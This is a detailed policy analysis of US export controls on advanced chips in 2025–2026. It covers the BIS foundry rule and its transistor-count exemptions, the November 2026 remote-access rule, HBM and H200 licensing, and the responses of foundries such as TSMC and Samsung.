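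The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. An exemption based only on transistor count would have been risky, because four dies with 9 billion transistors each make a package with 36 billion. The association also offered a narrower version that would not cover chips with HBM or an equivalent feature, such as connections to other dies. This seems better, because a chip that cannot exchange data quickly with a neighbouring die or a memory stack is not very useful as part of an AI processor. However, the foundry would have to find out whether the chip had such connections, and it would probably need the design file to do so.

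The rule is also hard to meet for prototypes, because a customer that wants bare dies for testing cannot easily provide a statement from an approved packager. Foundries often put designs from several customers on one wafer so that the customers can share the cost, then deliver a few hundred bare dies of each design, far too few to run a large AI system. The association suggested exempting up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer on each shared run. It also wanted BIS to exempt the test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, which may go to a packaging company and come straight back.

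Some harmless chips also exceed the limit, such as large processors for ordinary servers, which can have more than 30 billion transistors and no HBM. An approved designer can clear such a chip with a data sheet, but a Chinese designer cannot, even if the chip's AI performance is far below the limits.

### AI chips that it may miss

BIS considered a chip "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI processor if an approved packaging company had confirmed that it was below the transistor limit. This may be true of the best processors, but not of everything in 3A090.a. The hypothetical half-size A100, for example, falls under 3A090.a with only about 27 billion transistors.

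The simple formula would stop the chip, because 413 square millimetres at the maximum density gives 37.7 billion transistors, above the 30-billion limit. But a foundry that counted the transistors in the layout file would get the true, lower number and could overcome the presumption. The chip could also have HBM, since the 30-billion limit is the same with or without it. A Chinese designer would find it harder to buy HBM under the December 2024 rule than to meet the transistor limit.

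If the presumption were overcome, this chip would still meet the tests for 3A090.a and need an export license. But the foundry would again be relying on what the customer says about the chip's performance, a practice BIS wanted to end.

The gap is fairly wide. The A100 has a TPP of about 92 per billion transistors, so a smaller chip with the same design would reach a TPP of 1,600, the lowest level for 3A090.a, with about 17 billion transistors. Any version with between 17 billion and 30 billion transistors would be controlled for its performance but fall below the transistor limit. The new limit does cover a package like the two-die product with 33 billion transistors, which would not have triggered Red Flag 19, the earlier warning for foundries. But if the designer made each die 10 percent smaller, the package would have just under 30 billion transistors and would still belong in 3A090.a.

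A foundry also cannot tell from a transistor count who will use the chip. If a front company ordered phone chips for Huawei, the chips could easily pass the test, and the foundry would have to discover the connection another way.

BIS could have set the limit only a little lower without affecting phones. The limit would have to be about 17 billion to cover every chip of the A100's design that belongs in 3A090.a, and the formula already gives 15.1 billion for Apple's A14, a phone chip from 2020.

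## What changed for foundries in 2026?

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped letting foundries clear Chinese companies' chips by counting transistors. If a Chinese company designs a phone chip for a 7 nm process, the foundry now needs the same license as for a powerful AI processor, however few transistors the chip has. Before November, the foundry rule had a more basic problem because it depended on a license requirement in another regulation that BIS had announced in May 2025 it would not enforce.

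### The license requirement behind the presumption

Under the foundry rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a, the entry for the most powerful AI processors. This presumption only classifies the chip. Separate provisions determine whether the foundry needs a license, based on the chip's destination and recipient. Deliveries to China had been subject to a license requirement since 2022. For deliveries within Taiwan or to Germany, the requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, one day before the foundry rule.

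The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and added controls on the weights of some AI models. Industry and US partners protested, according to Morrison Foerster, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would replace the rule instead of enforcing it. But BIS did not repeal the text, so the worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations for the next 18 months while companies tried to work out which parts still applied.

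Suppose that in the summer of 2025 a designer in Singapore ordered a large 7 nm AI chip from TSMC and asked it to send the bare dies to a packaging company that was not on the approved list. TSMC would have had to presume that the dies were 3A090.a chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it would then have needed a license to ship them to Singapore. Without that requirement, the presumption would have mattered only if TSMC knew, or had reason to know, that the chips were for a Chinese-owned company, which is what a front company is set up to hide.

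### The April extension and the May guidance

The Bureau of Industry and Security continued to administer the foundry rule in 2026, which suggests that it considered the rule to be in force. On April 7, it extended the deadline for authorized chip designers to apply for the approved list from April 13 to December 31. Designers keep their provisional status for 180 days after applying, so a company that applies on the last day would keep it until June 29, 2027.

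BIS said the extra time was for both applicants and its own officials. It expected the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers, in addition to the 33 on the original list. But the extension did not settle whether a foundry needed a license to ship a presumed 3A090.a chip to a country outside the older controls.

The doubt even affected sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to these companies anywhere in the world. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into the section that contained the new worldwide requirement, but it did not move the requirement for the weaker chips in 3A090.b. If non-enforcement applied to everything the rule had put in the new section, sellers would have needed a license to supply a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia with the weaker chips but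 not with the stronger ones.

BIS rejected that reading on May 31, 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied everywhere outside the United States, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule.

This helped with known Chinese subsidiaries, but it arguably made the foundry problem worse. BIS explained that its non-enforcement policy covered these chips only when they were not for companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. A foundry with an order from an unknown designer in Singapore could take this as confirmation that it needed no license, as long as it did not know of a Chinese parent. The guidance did not mention the foundry rule.

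### Letters from Congress

Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim sent a letter about the issue in June. On August 6, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to state clearly that the foundry rule was still in effect. He warned that foundries could read the May 2025 announcement as permission to ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks the rule requires.

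Moolenaar also wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. The doubt was therefore more about what BIS could enforce than about what foundries were doing. TSMC was still under investigation over the dies that had reached Huawei, so it had little reason to test a lenient reading of the rule. A less cautious foundry might have tried one, and any foundry accused of a violation could have cited the ambiguity in its defence.

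His comparison with Sophgo is only partly convincing. Sophgo, the designer whose orders supplied Huawei, was a Chinese company, and BIS had just confirmed that chips for Chinese companies needed a license wherever the foundry delivered them. The weak point in 2026 was orders from companies outside China whose Chinese owners or customers the foundry could not identify.

Moolenaar offered two solutions. BIS could publish guidance like that of May 31 and say that the worldwide requirement still applied to exports by foundries. Or it could formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies into the regulations. He also asked for a staff briefing by August 31 on BIS's plans and whether it had found chips diverted because a foundry had ignored the rule.

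### The routes that BIS closed in November

On November 16, BIS filed a long rule that dealt mainly with Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Its press release, BIS (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes such rules itself. The release does not mention foundries. The rule took effect on November 19, three days after it was filed, whereas foundries had 15 days to prepare for the original version. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), notes a 90-day period for complying with certain parts, but it applies only to data centres that already serve Chinese customers. Shipments already on their way could qualify for a 30-day grace period.

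Under the 2025 rule, a foundry could overcome the presumption with a data sheet from an approved or authorized designer, or with a transistor count confirmed by either the foundry or an approved packaging company. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the amendments leave fewer of these options for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a license. BIS said the change would give the US government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced chip plants in third countries.

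The South Korean trade newspaper ETNews gives the details. As 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains, both forms of the transistor count are now closed to a designer if it is located in one of the affected countries or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The affected countries are those in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Only the data sheet from an approved or authorized designer remains. Combined with the 2025 conditions for those two statuses, the result is:

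| Where the designer is located or ultimately owned | Data sheet | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| Macau or a D:5 country, including China | Unavailable, because the designer cannot get either status | Closed |
| Other affected countries | Available if the designer has either status | Closed |
| Anywhere else | Available if the designer has either status | Open |

Chinese designers therefore can no longer overcome the presumption. This also closes the gap that let some 3A090.a chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors pass the transistor test. A Chinese company can't use that gap even through a subsidiary in Taiwan or Europe, if the foundry knows who the ultimate parent is.

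The change also affects honest designers in the five added countries. Suppose a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners orders a 7 nm AI chip of 400 square millimetres with a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,200. At 65 million transistors per square millimetre, the chip has about 26 billion. Until November, the foundry could have packaged it in Taiwan, confirmed the transistor count from the design file and overcome the presumption. Now the start-up must first get onto the approved list. It cannot become an authorized designer in the meantime, because companies based in Singapore are not eligible.

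BIS chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. 이 describes the scheme that the foundry change is meant to stop: Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, keep each chip below the transistor limit, and have a foundry in South Korea or Taiwan make it. But a front company can also register in Japan or Germany, where a designer can still use a transistor count. The foundry would then have to discover the hidden owner itself.

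### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, the control on AI model weights and several license exceptions. BIS restored the earlier license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added the five new countries. The Secretary of Commerce can name more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for Chinese-owned companies still need a license anywhere in the world. A new license requirement covers chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to such companies.

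The license requirement for the five countries exempts companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the seller reports the transactions. This should help an American company with a design subsidiary in Singapore. Because of the subsidiary's location, the foundry can't use the transistor count to overcome the presumption that the subsidiary's chip is a 3A090.a chip, so it may still have to treat it as one. But if the exemption applies, the foundry can deliver the chip to the subsidiary without a license.

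Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two parts of the old framework: the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, and License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which foundries can use to send controlled chips to packaging plants.

Moolenaar's second solution was to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and impose a separate worldwide requirement on foundries. BIS mentions no such requirement in its summary of the rule. The provisions it describes depend on the destination, the owner of the receiving company and the use of the chip. On that description, the law is clearer than before, but the original gap partly remains. If an unapproved designer in Japan wants bare dies delivered to an unapproved packager there, the foundry must still presume that they are 3A090.a chips, but it may need no license unless it has reason to suspect a Chinese owner, a restricted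 destination or a restricted use.

### The example orders under the new text

Nothing changes for the American laptop chip. Its designer is on the approved list, so the foundry can still rely on the data sheet.

The rules are slightly more complicated for the same company's data-centre processor, which has a TPP of 16,000. In the earlier example, the foundry sent the dies to a packaging plant in Malaysia, which is now one of the five countries for which 3A090.a chips need a license. The foundry can still use the exception for manufacturing if the plant has no Chinese parent and meets the other conditions. If the plant belongs to an American company, the exemption for US-owned companies may also apply.

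The rules are the same for the start-up in Taiwan, but it has to apply for the approved list by December 31, 2026. Its 7 nm AI chip has about 32.5 billion transistors, too many to qualify under the rule for chips with fewer than 30 billion, so the company depends on its status as an authorized designer. If BIS rejects the application or takes more than 180 days to decide, the start-up loses the right to vouch for its own chip. It could still qualify by transistor count, because Taiwan is not an affected country, but it would have to reduce the number of transistors to below 30 billion.

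The November rule makes the biggest difference for the Chinese phone chip. The chip has 15 billion transistors, half the limit, so in 2025 a transistor count was enough to clear it. Now the foundry has to treat it as an AI processor for data centres and apply for a license.

The application would probably face a presumption of denial. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed case-by-case review of some fairly powerful AI processors, including Nvidia's H200, but only for exports from the United States to China or Macau, and the phone chip would leave from Taiwan. Under these rules, an American AI processor can get a more favourable review than a Chinese phone chip that performs far below every limit. Officials could still approve the phone chip, and its low performance would be a good reason to do so.

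The same applies to the 16 nm television chip with 2.7 billion transistors. According to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report, neither a low transistor count nor the absence of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) guarantees an exemption.

The 16/14 nm threshold dates from January 2025, as does the presumption that every chip below it is for data centres. The change in 2026 is that a Chinese designer can no longer prove otherwise. Some news reports give the impression that BIS had just extended the rule to these older processes. The headline of Morales' article, for example, refers to rules that "flag decade-old 16nm and 14nm nodes".

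Chinese phone makers can still buy finished chips from foreign designers. MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer, is on the approved list, so a foundry can rely on a data sheet to make its phone chips, and MediaTek can sell them in China if no other restriction applies. The November change affects Chinese companies that design their own chips and need a foreign plant to make them.

### How TSMC and Samsung responded

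TSMC has publicly confirmed very little. It told Reuters by email on November 20 that it knew about the new rules, would comply with them where they applied, and did not comment on market rumours. The rest of the Reuters story, which The Straits Times published as *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), comes mainly from two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The two people said TSMC had ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customers obtained US licenses. According to TSMC guidance they had seen, Chinese designers would generally be limited to its 28 nm and 40 nm processes. Even on those processes, their chips could not use HBM or advanced packaging, which joins several dies or connects them to memory.

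The halt at 16 nm follows directly from the rule, but the presumption does not cover ordinary 28 nm chips. If the two people described the guidance correctly, TSMC's conditions on older chips are stricter than the presumption requires. A plausible reason is that the performance limits apply to processors from any process, and a customer could use advanced packaging to combine many older dies into a product above the limits. Banning advanced packaging saves TSMC from having to work out what the finished product can do.

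Many designers could not simply move their chips to an older process. The phone chip with 15 billion transistors covers about 165 square millimetres at 7 nm. At the density of the Cerebras chip, which TSMC made at 16 nm, it would cover more than 550 square millimetres, far too much for a phone. At 28 nm it would be even larger. A television chip with 2.7 billion transistors would be easier to redesign, though the new version would need more silicon and use more power.

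The two people also said TSMC was looking more closely at customers' locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. Checking major shareholders goes further than the foundry provisions, which depend on the designer's location and ultimate parent. A Chinese fund with 30 percent of a Taiwanese designer would not normally be its ultimate parent. But BIS also expects foundries complying with the new data-centre restrictions to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so TSMC has a reason to ask about smaller stakes.

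These checks may explain why the disruption reached customers outside China. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed them. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry could use a transistor count without filling in the vetting form. From November 19, it could use the count only if it knew the designer's location and ultimate owner. TSMC had 534 customers in 2025 and three days between the rule's filing and its effective date, so some delays were likely even for legitimate customers.

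Another unnamed source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process before November 19. Reuters could not verify how those orders were arranged, but they could have been legal. For example, a 260-square-millimetre 7 nm AI chip with a TPP just under 1,600 would have fewer than 24 billion transistors even at the maximum density for the process, so the foundry could have cleared it with the simple formula and an acceptable packager. The chip would have been below every performance limit in 3A090 but had about two-thirds of the computing power of Nvidia's H20. The new rule therefore blocks some AI chips that complied with the old one, as well as chips from companies that cheated.

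There is less evidence about Samsung. The Financial Times reported on November 19 that Samsung, like TSMC, had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. According to Faisal's summary of that report, both companies told the affected customers that certain deliveries would stop while they applied for licenses. That would make the suspension formally temporary, but its length depends on how BIS treats the applications.

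### The effect on South Korean packaging companies

The November rule also reduced the value of being an approved packaging company. BIS had approved 24 companies to confirm transistor counts, and a small designer without approved status often found it easiest to get a count from one of them. That count no longer helps a designer if it or its ultimate owner is based in one of the affected countries. Six of the 24 companies are South Korean, according to 이: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco.

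These companies can still package chips for approved and authorized designers and vouch for chips from unapproved designers in countries such as Japan. They are likely to lose orders from smaller designers in China and Southeast Asia, and 이 reports concern about harm to the South Korean industry. Samsung is more exposed than the other five because it makes chips as well as packaging them. If it cannot get a license for a Chinese customer's 14 nm chip, it loses both the wafer order and the packaging work.

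## How do the memory and foundry rules fit with the other controls?

A Chinese company that can no longer have its processor made in Taiwan or South Korea has other ways to get AI computing power. It can buy finished processors from an American designer. It can have the logic die made in China and add imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or use Chinese suppliers for everything. It can also rent processors in another country. A different US control applies to each route. The table gives the position in early December 2026 for a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List:

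| Route | Control | Who must comply | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy finished processors for use in China | Performance limits in entry 3A090 | The seller | Case-by-case review up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the chips leave from the United States; otherwise presumption of denial |
| Buy finished processors for a subsidiary abroad | The same limits, applied because of the Chinese parent | The seller | Presumption of denial |
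| Have its own design made abroad | Foundry rule | The foundry and the packaging company | License for every logic chip at or below 16/14 nm, normally with a presumption of denial |
| Combine a Chinese logic die with imported HBM | Entry 3A090.c | The memory maker and any reseller | Presumption of denial, with an exception for some older stacks |
| Make everything in China | Controls on machines, software and American expertise | Toolmakers and American staff | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips |
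| Rent processors abroad | Data-centre control of November 2026 | The chip seller, and later the data centre | License above a computing threshold, with case-by-case review |

### Finished processors

Until 2025, the limits on finished processors did not depend on memory. That April, Nvidia disclosed that the US government required a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The government notified the company directly and did not change the published tests.

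A limit on memory bandwidth entered the regulations in January 2026, with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for processors that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The second figure counts all the traffic between a processor and its working memory, whether that memory is HBM in the same package or graphics memory on the circuit board. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By the manufacturers' published specifications, the limits sort four well-known processors as follows:

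| Processor | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | No |

A processor with seven HBM3 stacks at full speed would pass the bandwidth test, and one with eight would fail it by less than 1 percent. The rule doesn't limit memory capacity, although the applicant has to state it. This omission matters for language models because capacity determines how many users' caches fit on a chip.

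The seller also has to meet a list of conditions, including these:

- Its exports of the model to China and Macau can add up to no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports cannot delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, on US territory.
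- The buyer cannot be a military user and must screen the people who use the chips remotely. The seller gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The cap is half of a chip's American sales, so a chip sold only in China has a cap of zero. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* concludes that the rule restricts China-only models and the products of smaller chip companies. Oddly, Nvidia cannot use the new policy for the H20 unless it has sold that chip in the United States, but it can use the policy for the H200, which has almost seven times the computing power. According to the rule's summary, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The regulation itself gives no such date, so it is unclear whether a later chip below the limits would qualify.

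The cap is high for the H200. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumes that 85 percent went to American customers. The cap is half of those American sales, or 850,000 chips. It will not rise much, because American buyers have mostly moved on to newer chips. IFP, another Washington think tank, says Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, more than twice what the cap would allow.

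Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. Taiwanese plants make the H200, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States for testing before sending them to China. A shipment straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. So does a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting an H200 in China than in Germany.

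The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would add a further check on this route. It would give Congress 30 days to review planned licenses for advanced AI chips going to China and other countries of concern, and a procedure for blocking them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026.

### The memory inside a licensed processor

An H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E, so if Nvidia exported 850,000 H200s to China, the country would receive about 5.1 million stacks. The January rule changed the review policy only for processors, so an application to sell a Chinese chip designer even one HBM3E stack separately still faces a presumption of denial by BIS.

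Allowing H200 exports works against the memory and foundry controls if the United States wants to limit how much AI computing power China has. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that exports at the cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 level, with an even larger gain for running models because of the memory that comes with the chips. The policies are compatible if the aim is to stop China from building its own AI chip industry. Huawei cannot put an H200's memory into its own processors without destroying a more valuable product, and every H200 sold in China competes with a Chinese chip. BIS gave both reasons when it restricted HBM in 2024, but the January 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with the aim of limiting China's computing power.

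The licensed chips also compete with American ones for memory. IFP calculates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s. Each H200 uses six memory stacks and each B200 uses eight of the same type, so either quantity requires 600,000 stacks. The 75,000 B200s would have about 1.7 times as much computing power as the 100,000 H200s. The figure for delayed B200s is an upper estimate, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase output at all.

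The January conditions only partly address this. The seller must certify that it is not diverting foundry capacity from chips for American users, but the rule doesn't require a similar certification for memory. The condition on delays would apply if an HBM shortage delayed Nvidia's own American orders, but not if Nvidia's purchases left a competitor such as AMD short of HBM.

### Chinese designs made abroad

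Since November 2026, a foundry has had to treat any advanced logic chip from a Chinese designer as a top AI processor, however few transistors it has. If the design uses HBM, the memory rule applies as well.

Suppose a designer in Shanghai wants TSMC to make a 7 nm AI chip and package it in Taiwan with HBM3 from SK hynix. TSMC would need a license to ship the finished processor. SK hynix would probably need one too, even though the stacks would only go from South Korea to Taiwan, because it would know they were for a Chinese company. BIS would review both applications with a presumption of denial. The finished chip would not qualify for case-by-case review because it would ship from Taiwan, and the designer would also have no American sales to count toward the cap.

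Refusing either the foundry license or the memory license is enough to stop the project, so the memory rule works as a second barrier if the foundry rule fails. Sophgo, the Chinese designer whose orders supplied Huawei, received bare dies without memory. Under today's rules, a company that did the same would still have to obtain high-bandwidth memory.

### Chips made in China

A designer that uses a Chinese foundry avoids the foundry rule in practice, because the die never leaves China and the foundry has little reason to ask BIS for permission. The memory rule still restricts the HBM that goes next to the die, and the equipment controls limit the number and quality of dies the foundry can make.

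The October 2022 restrictions on machines, parts and American help apply to Chinese plants that make logic chips at or below the 16/14 nm node, or with non-planar transistors. The most important machines are for lithography. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Netherlands does not let it sell them to China. A Chinese plant can still print fine features with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and causes more defects.

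The equipment controls depend on allied governments much more than the memory control does, because BIS largely exempts machines from the Netherlands and Japan but not memory from South Korea. US rules would therefore stop a smaller share of the affected exports if the Netherlands relaxed its equipment policy than if South Korea relaxed its HBM policy.

The foundry and memory rules become less effective as Chinese plants learn to make the same products, and how soon that happens depends on the plants' access to equipment. The definition of advanced DRAM determines how strictly BIS treats a memory plant's orders for machines, so it may matter more in the long run than the ban on HBM stacks.

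### Computing power rented abroad

For most of the period since 2022, a Chinese company could legally avoid all of these controls by renting computing power. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia that had lawfully bought Nvidia processors could rent them to a customer in Beijing, who could train a model on them without receiving any hardware.

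The November 2026 rule does not declare renting to be an export. Instead, it attaches a condition to the processors. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a license if they know that the data centre will give companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country access to a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That corresponds to the following numbers of processors:

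| Processor | Number with a combined TPP of 12 million | Their combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB version) | About 2,400 | 4.9 million GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | About 760 | 3.6 million GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | About 570 | 3.4 million GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | About 330 | 2.7 million GB/s |

In H200s, this is about 760 processors, or 95 of the usual eight-processor servers. That is a small cluster for a company that trains large models, but it could serve about 54,000 people at once without any license under this control. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so with the 70 GB model from the earlier example, it has room for 71 users with caches of 1 GB each. It could in theory give each of them 34 tokens per second.

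The threshold counts only arithmetic. As the table shows, a Chinese customer that stays below it gets almost twice as much memory bandwidth from A100s as from B200s, although it must buy seven times as many chips. Bandwidth is often the limit when running language models, so the older chips are a better use of the allowance for that purpose.

The control also applies when the use of the chips changes after delivery. Suppose a company in Japan buys 2,000 H200s and rents 600 to a Chinese customer. Those 600 chips have a combined TPP of 9.5 million, so the sale needs no license under this control. A year later, the customer asks to rent 800 in total, which raises the combined TPP to 12.7 million. The Japanese company now needs a license, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export. If the company were in Malaysia, the seller would usually have needed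 a license for the original sale too, because Malaysia is one of the five countries that BIS added in November.

The rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting 800 H200s evenly between two buildings and running them as one system. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected providers would have more than nine times the threshold in total, without exceeding it at any site. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the processors have to exchange results constantly. It would work much better for serving users, since each site can handle requests on its own. If the customer's software balanced traffic between the sites, BIS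 might argue that they were linked.

Foreign-made products are sometimes exempt from US export rules because they contain only a small share of controlled American parts. The data-centre control has no such exemption. If a Taiwanese company builds a server around a few American processors, the processors remain subject to the control even inside the server.

#### Why loose memory is excluded

The data-centre control covers processors and the equipment that contains them, but not 3A090.c, the entry for HBM on its own. The exclusion makes little difference to what a Chinese customer can rent, because data centres install finished processors, which already count toward the threshold through their total processing performance (TPP).

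The exclusion of loose HBM from the control makes a bigger difference to memory makers. SK hynix sells stacks that go into Nvidia processors, and some of those processors will end up in data centres with Chinese customers. If the control covered loose HBM, SK hynix might have to ask about the tenants of a data centre that Nvidia's customer had not yet chosen. Foundries have no such relief. BIS lists foreign foundries, along with data centres and chip exporters, among the companies that must check their customers carefully to comply.

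#### Exemptions and existing services

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user, because it does not consider them a comparable security threat. The exemption helps Chinese online retailers and social media companies that serve foreign customers. It will be hard to enforce because the same processors can switch from ranking videos to running a language model, and the data centre may have to rely on the customer to say what they are doing. Before 2025, foundries similarly relied on customers' claims about chip performance.

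Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license. Without one, they must stop providing those services or "face future export restrictions". It is also somewhat unclear whether their earlier conduct was legal. BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 had told "bona fide" operators that, until further notice, they did not need to stop using their chips. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the guidance did not define "bona fide". Morrison Foerster writes that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether past arrangements were legal.

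The United States can act against a host country as well as an operator. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

Even so, renting is now one of the easier routes. BIS reviews these applications case by case, and its description of the new control includes no limit on how powerful each chip can be. A Chinese company could therefore get permission to use B200s in Japan, although BIS would normally refuse to let it import them or buy them for its own Japanese subsidiary.

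Congress could give BIS firmer legal authority to regulate the rental of controlled processors. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export control law to cover remote access to controlled technology. For now, BIS has to regulate rental through its controls on shipping the processors, which gives it less influence over a data centre that needs no more American chips.

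### What happens when one layer gives way

The memory and foundry rules restrict two parts of the same product, so the scarcer part determines how many processors China can make. Suppose Chinese designers have a million logic dies and two million HBM stacks, and each processor needs one die and four stacks. They can build 500,000 processors. If the United States tightened the foundry rule and halved their supply of dies, they could still build 500,000, and the cut would limit production only once they obtained more memory. If the United States instead left them with a million dies and allowed them another million stacks, production would rise to 750,000.

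This calculation excludes finished and rented processors because they come with their own memory. Every H200 that BIS licenses adds to China's computing power, however well the memory and foundry rules work. The strictest controls apply to components, and the more lenient ones to complete chips and computing services. This arrangement protects American chip designers' sales and holds back their Chinese competitors, but it leaves gaps in the limits on China's total computing power.

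Nearly all the layers also depend on finding out who owns the customer. Foundries, memory makers, chip sellers and data centres all have to ask where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A front company in Japan that hides its Chinese parent from TSMC could use the same false papers with SK hynix, Nvidia and a cloud provider, so one deception can defeat several layers at once.

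### Subsidiaries of listed companies

Ownership also matters for the Entity List. On its own, the list covers only the companies it names, so an unlisted subsidiary can often buy things that its parent cannot. BIS closed this gap on September 30, 2025, with the Affiliates Rule. Under the rule, as described in BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), Entity List restrictions automatically cover any company that listed organisations own at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. Their stakes are added together, so a chip designer owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another is covered, even though neither controls it.

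The Affiliates Rule had been in force for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to that truce. In a matching concession, China suspended its own controls on 16 American organisations for two more months from November 10, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return in January 2027.

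For the most important memory and foundry orders, the suspension changes little. A Chinese designer already needs a license for HBM3, and for any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, whether or not a listed company owns it. The difference lies in what those rules leave open:

| Order | While the suspension lasts | If the Affiliates Rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 for an unlisted designer that is 60 percent owned by Huawei | Possible under License Exception HBM, if every condition is met and the memory is not for Huawei | Barred, because the designer is treated like Huawei |
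| An ordinary 28 nm chip from a foreign foundry for the same designer | Outside the foundry rule's presumption | Subject to the restrictions on Huawei, which reach even slow chips made with US technology |
| A 5 nm chip for a Japanese designer in which a listed Chinese company holds exactly half the shares | A data sheet may be enough, if the designer's ultimate parent is not Chinese | Entity List restrictions apply, whatever the data sheet shows |

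Suppliers could no longer check only a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. To find out whether several listed companies together own half of a customer, a foundry or memory maker would have to trace minority stakes through every holding company in between. TSMC's reported checks on customers' major shareholders would be good preparation for this.

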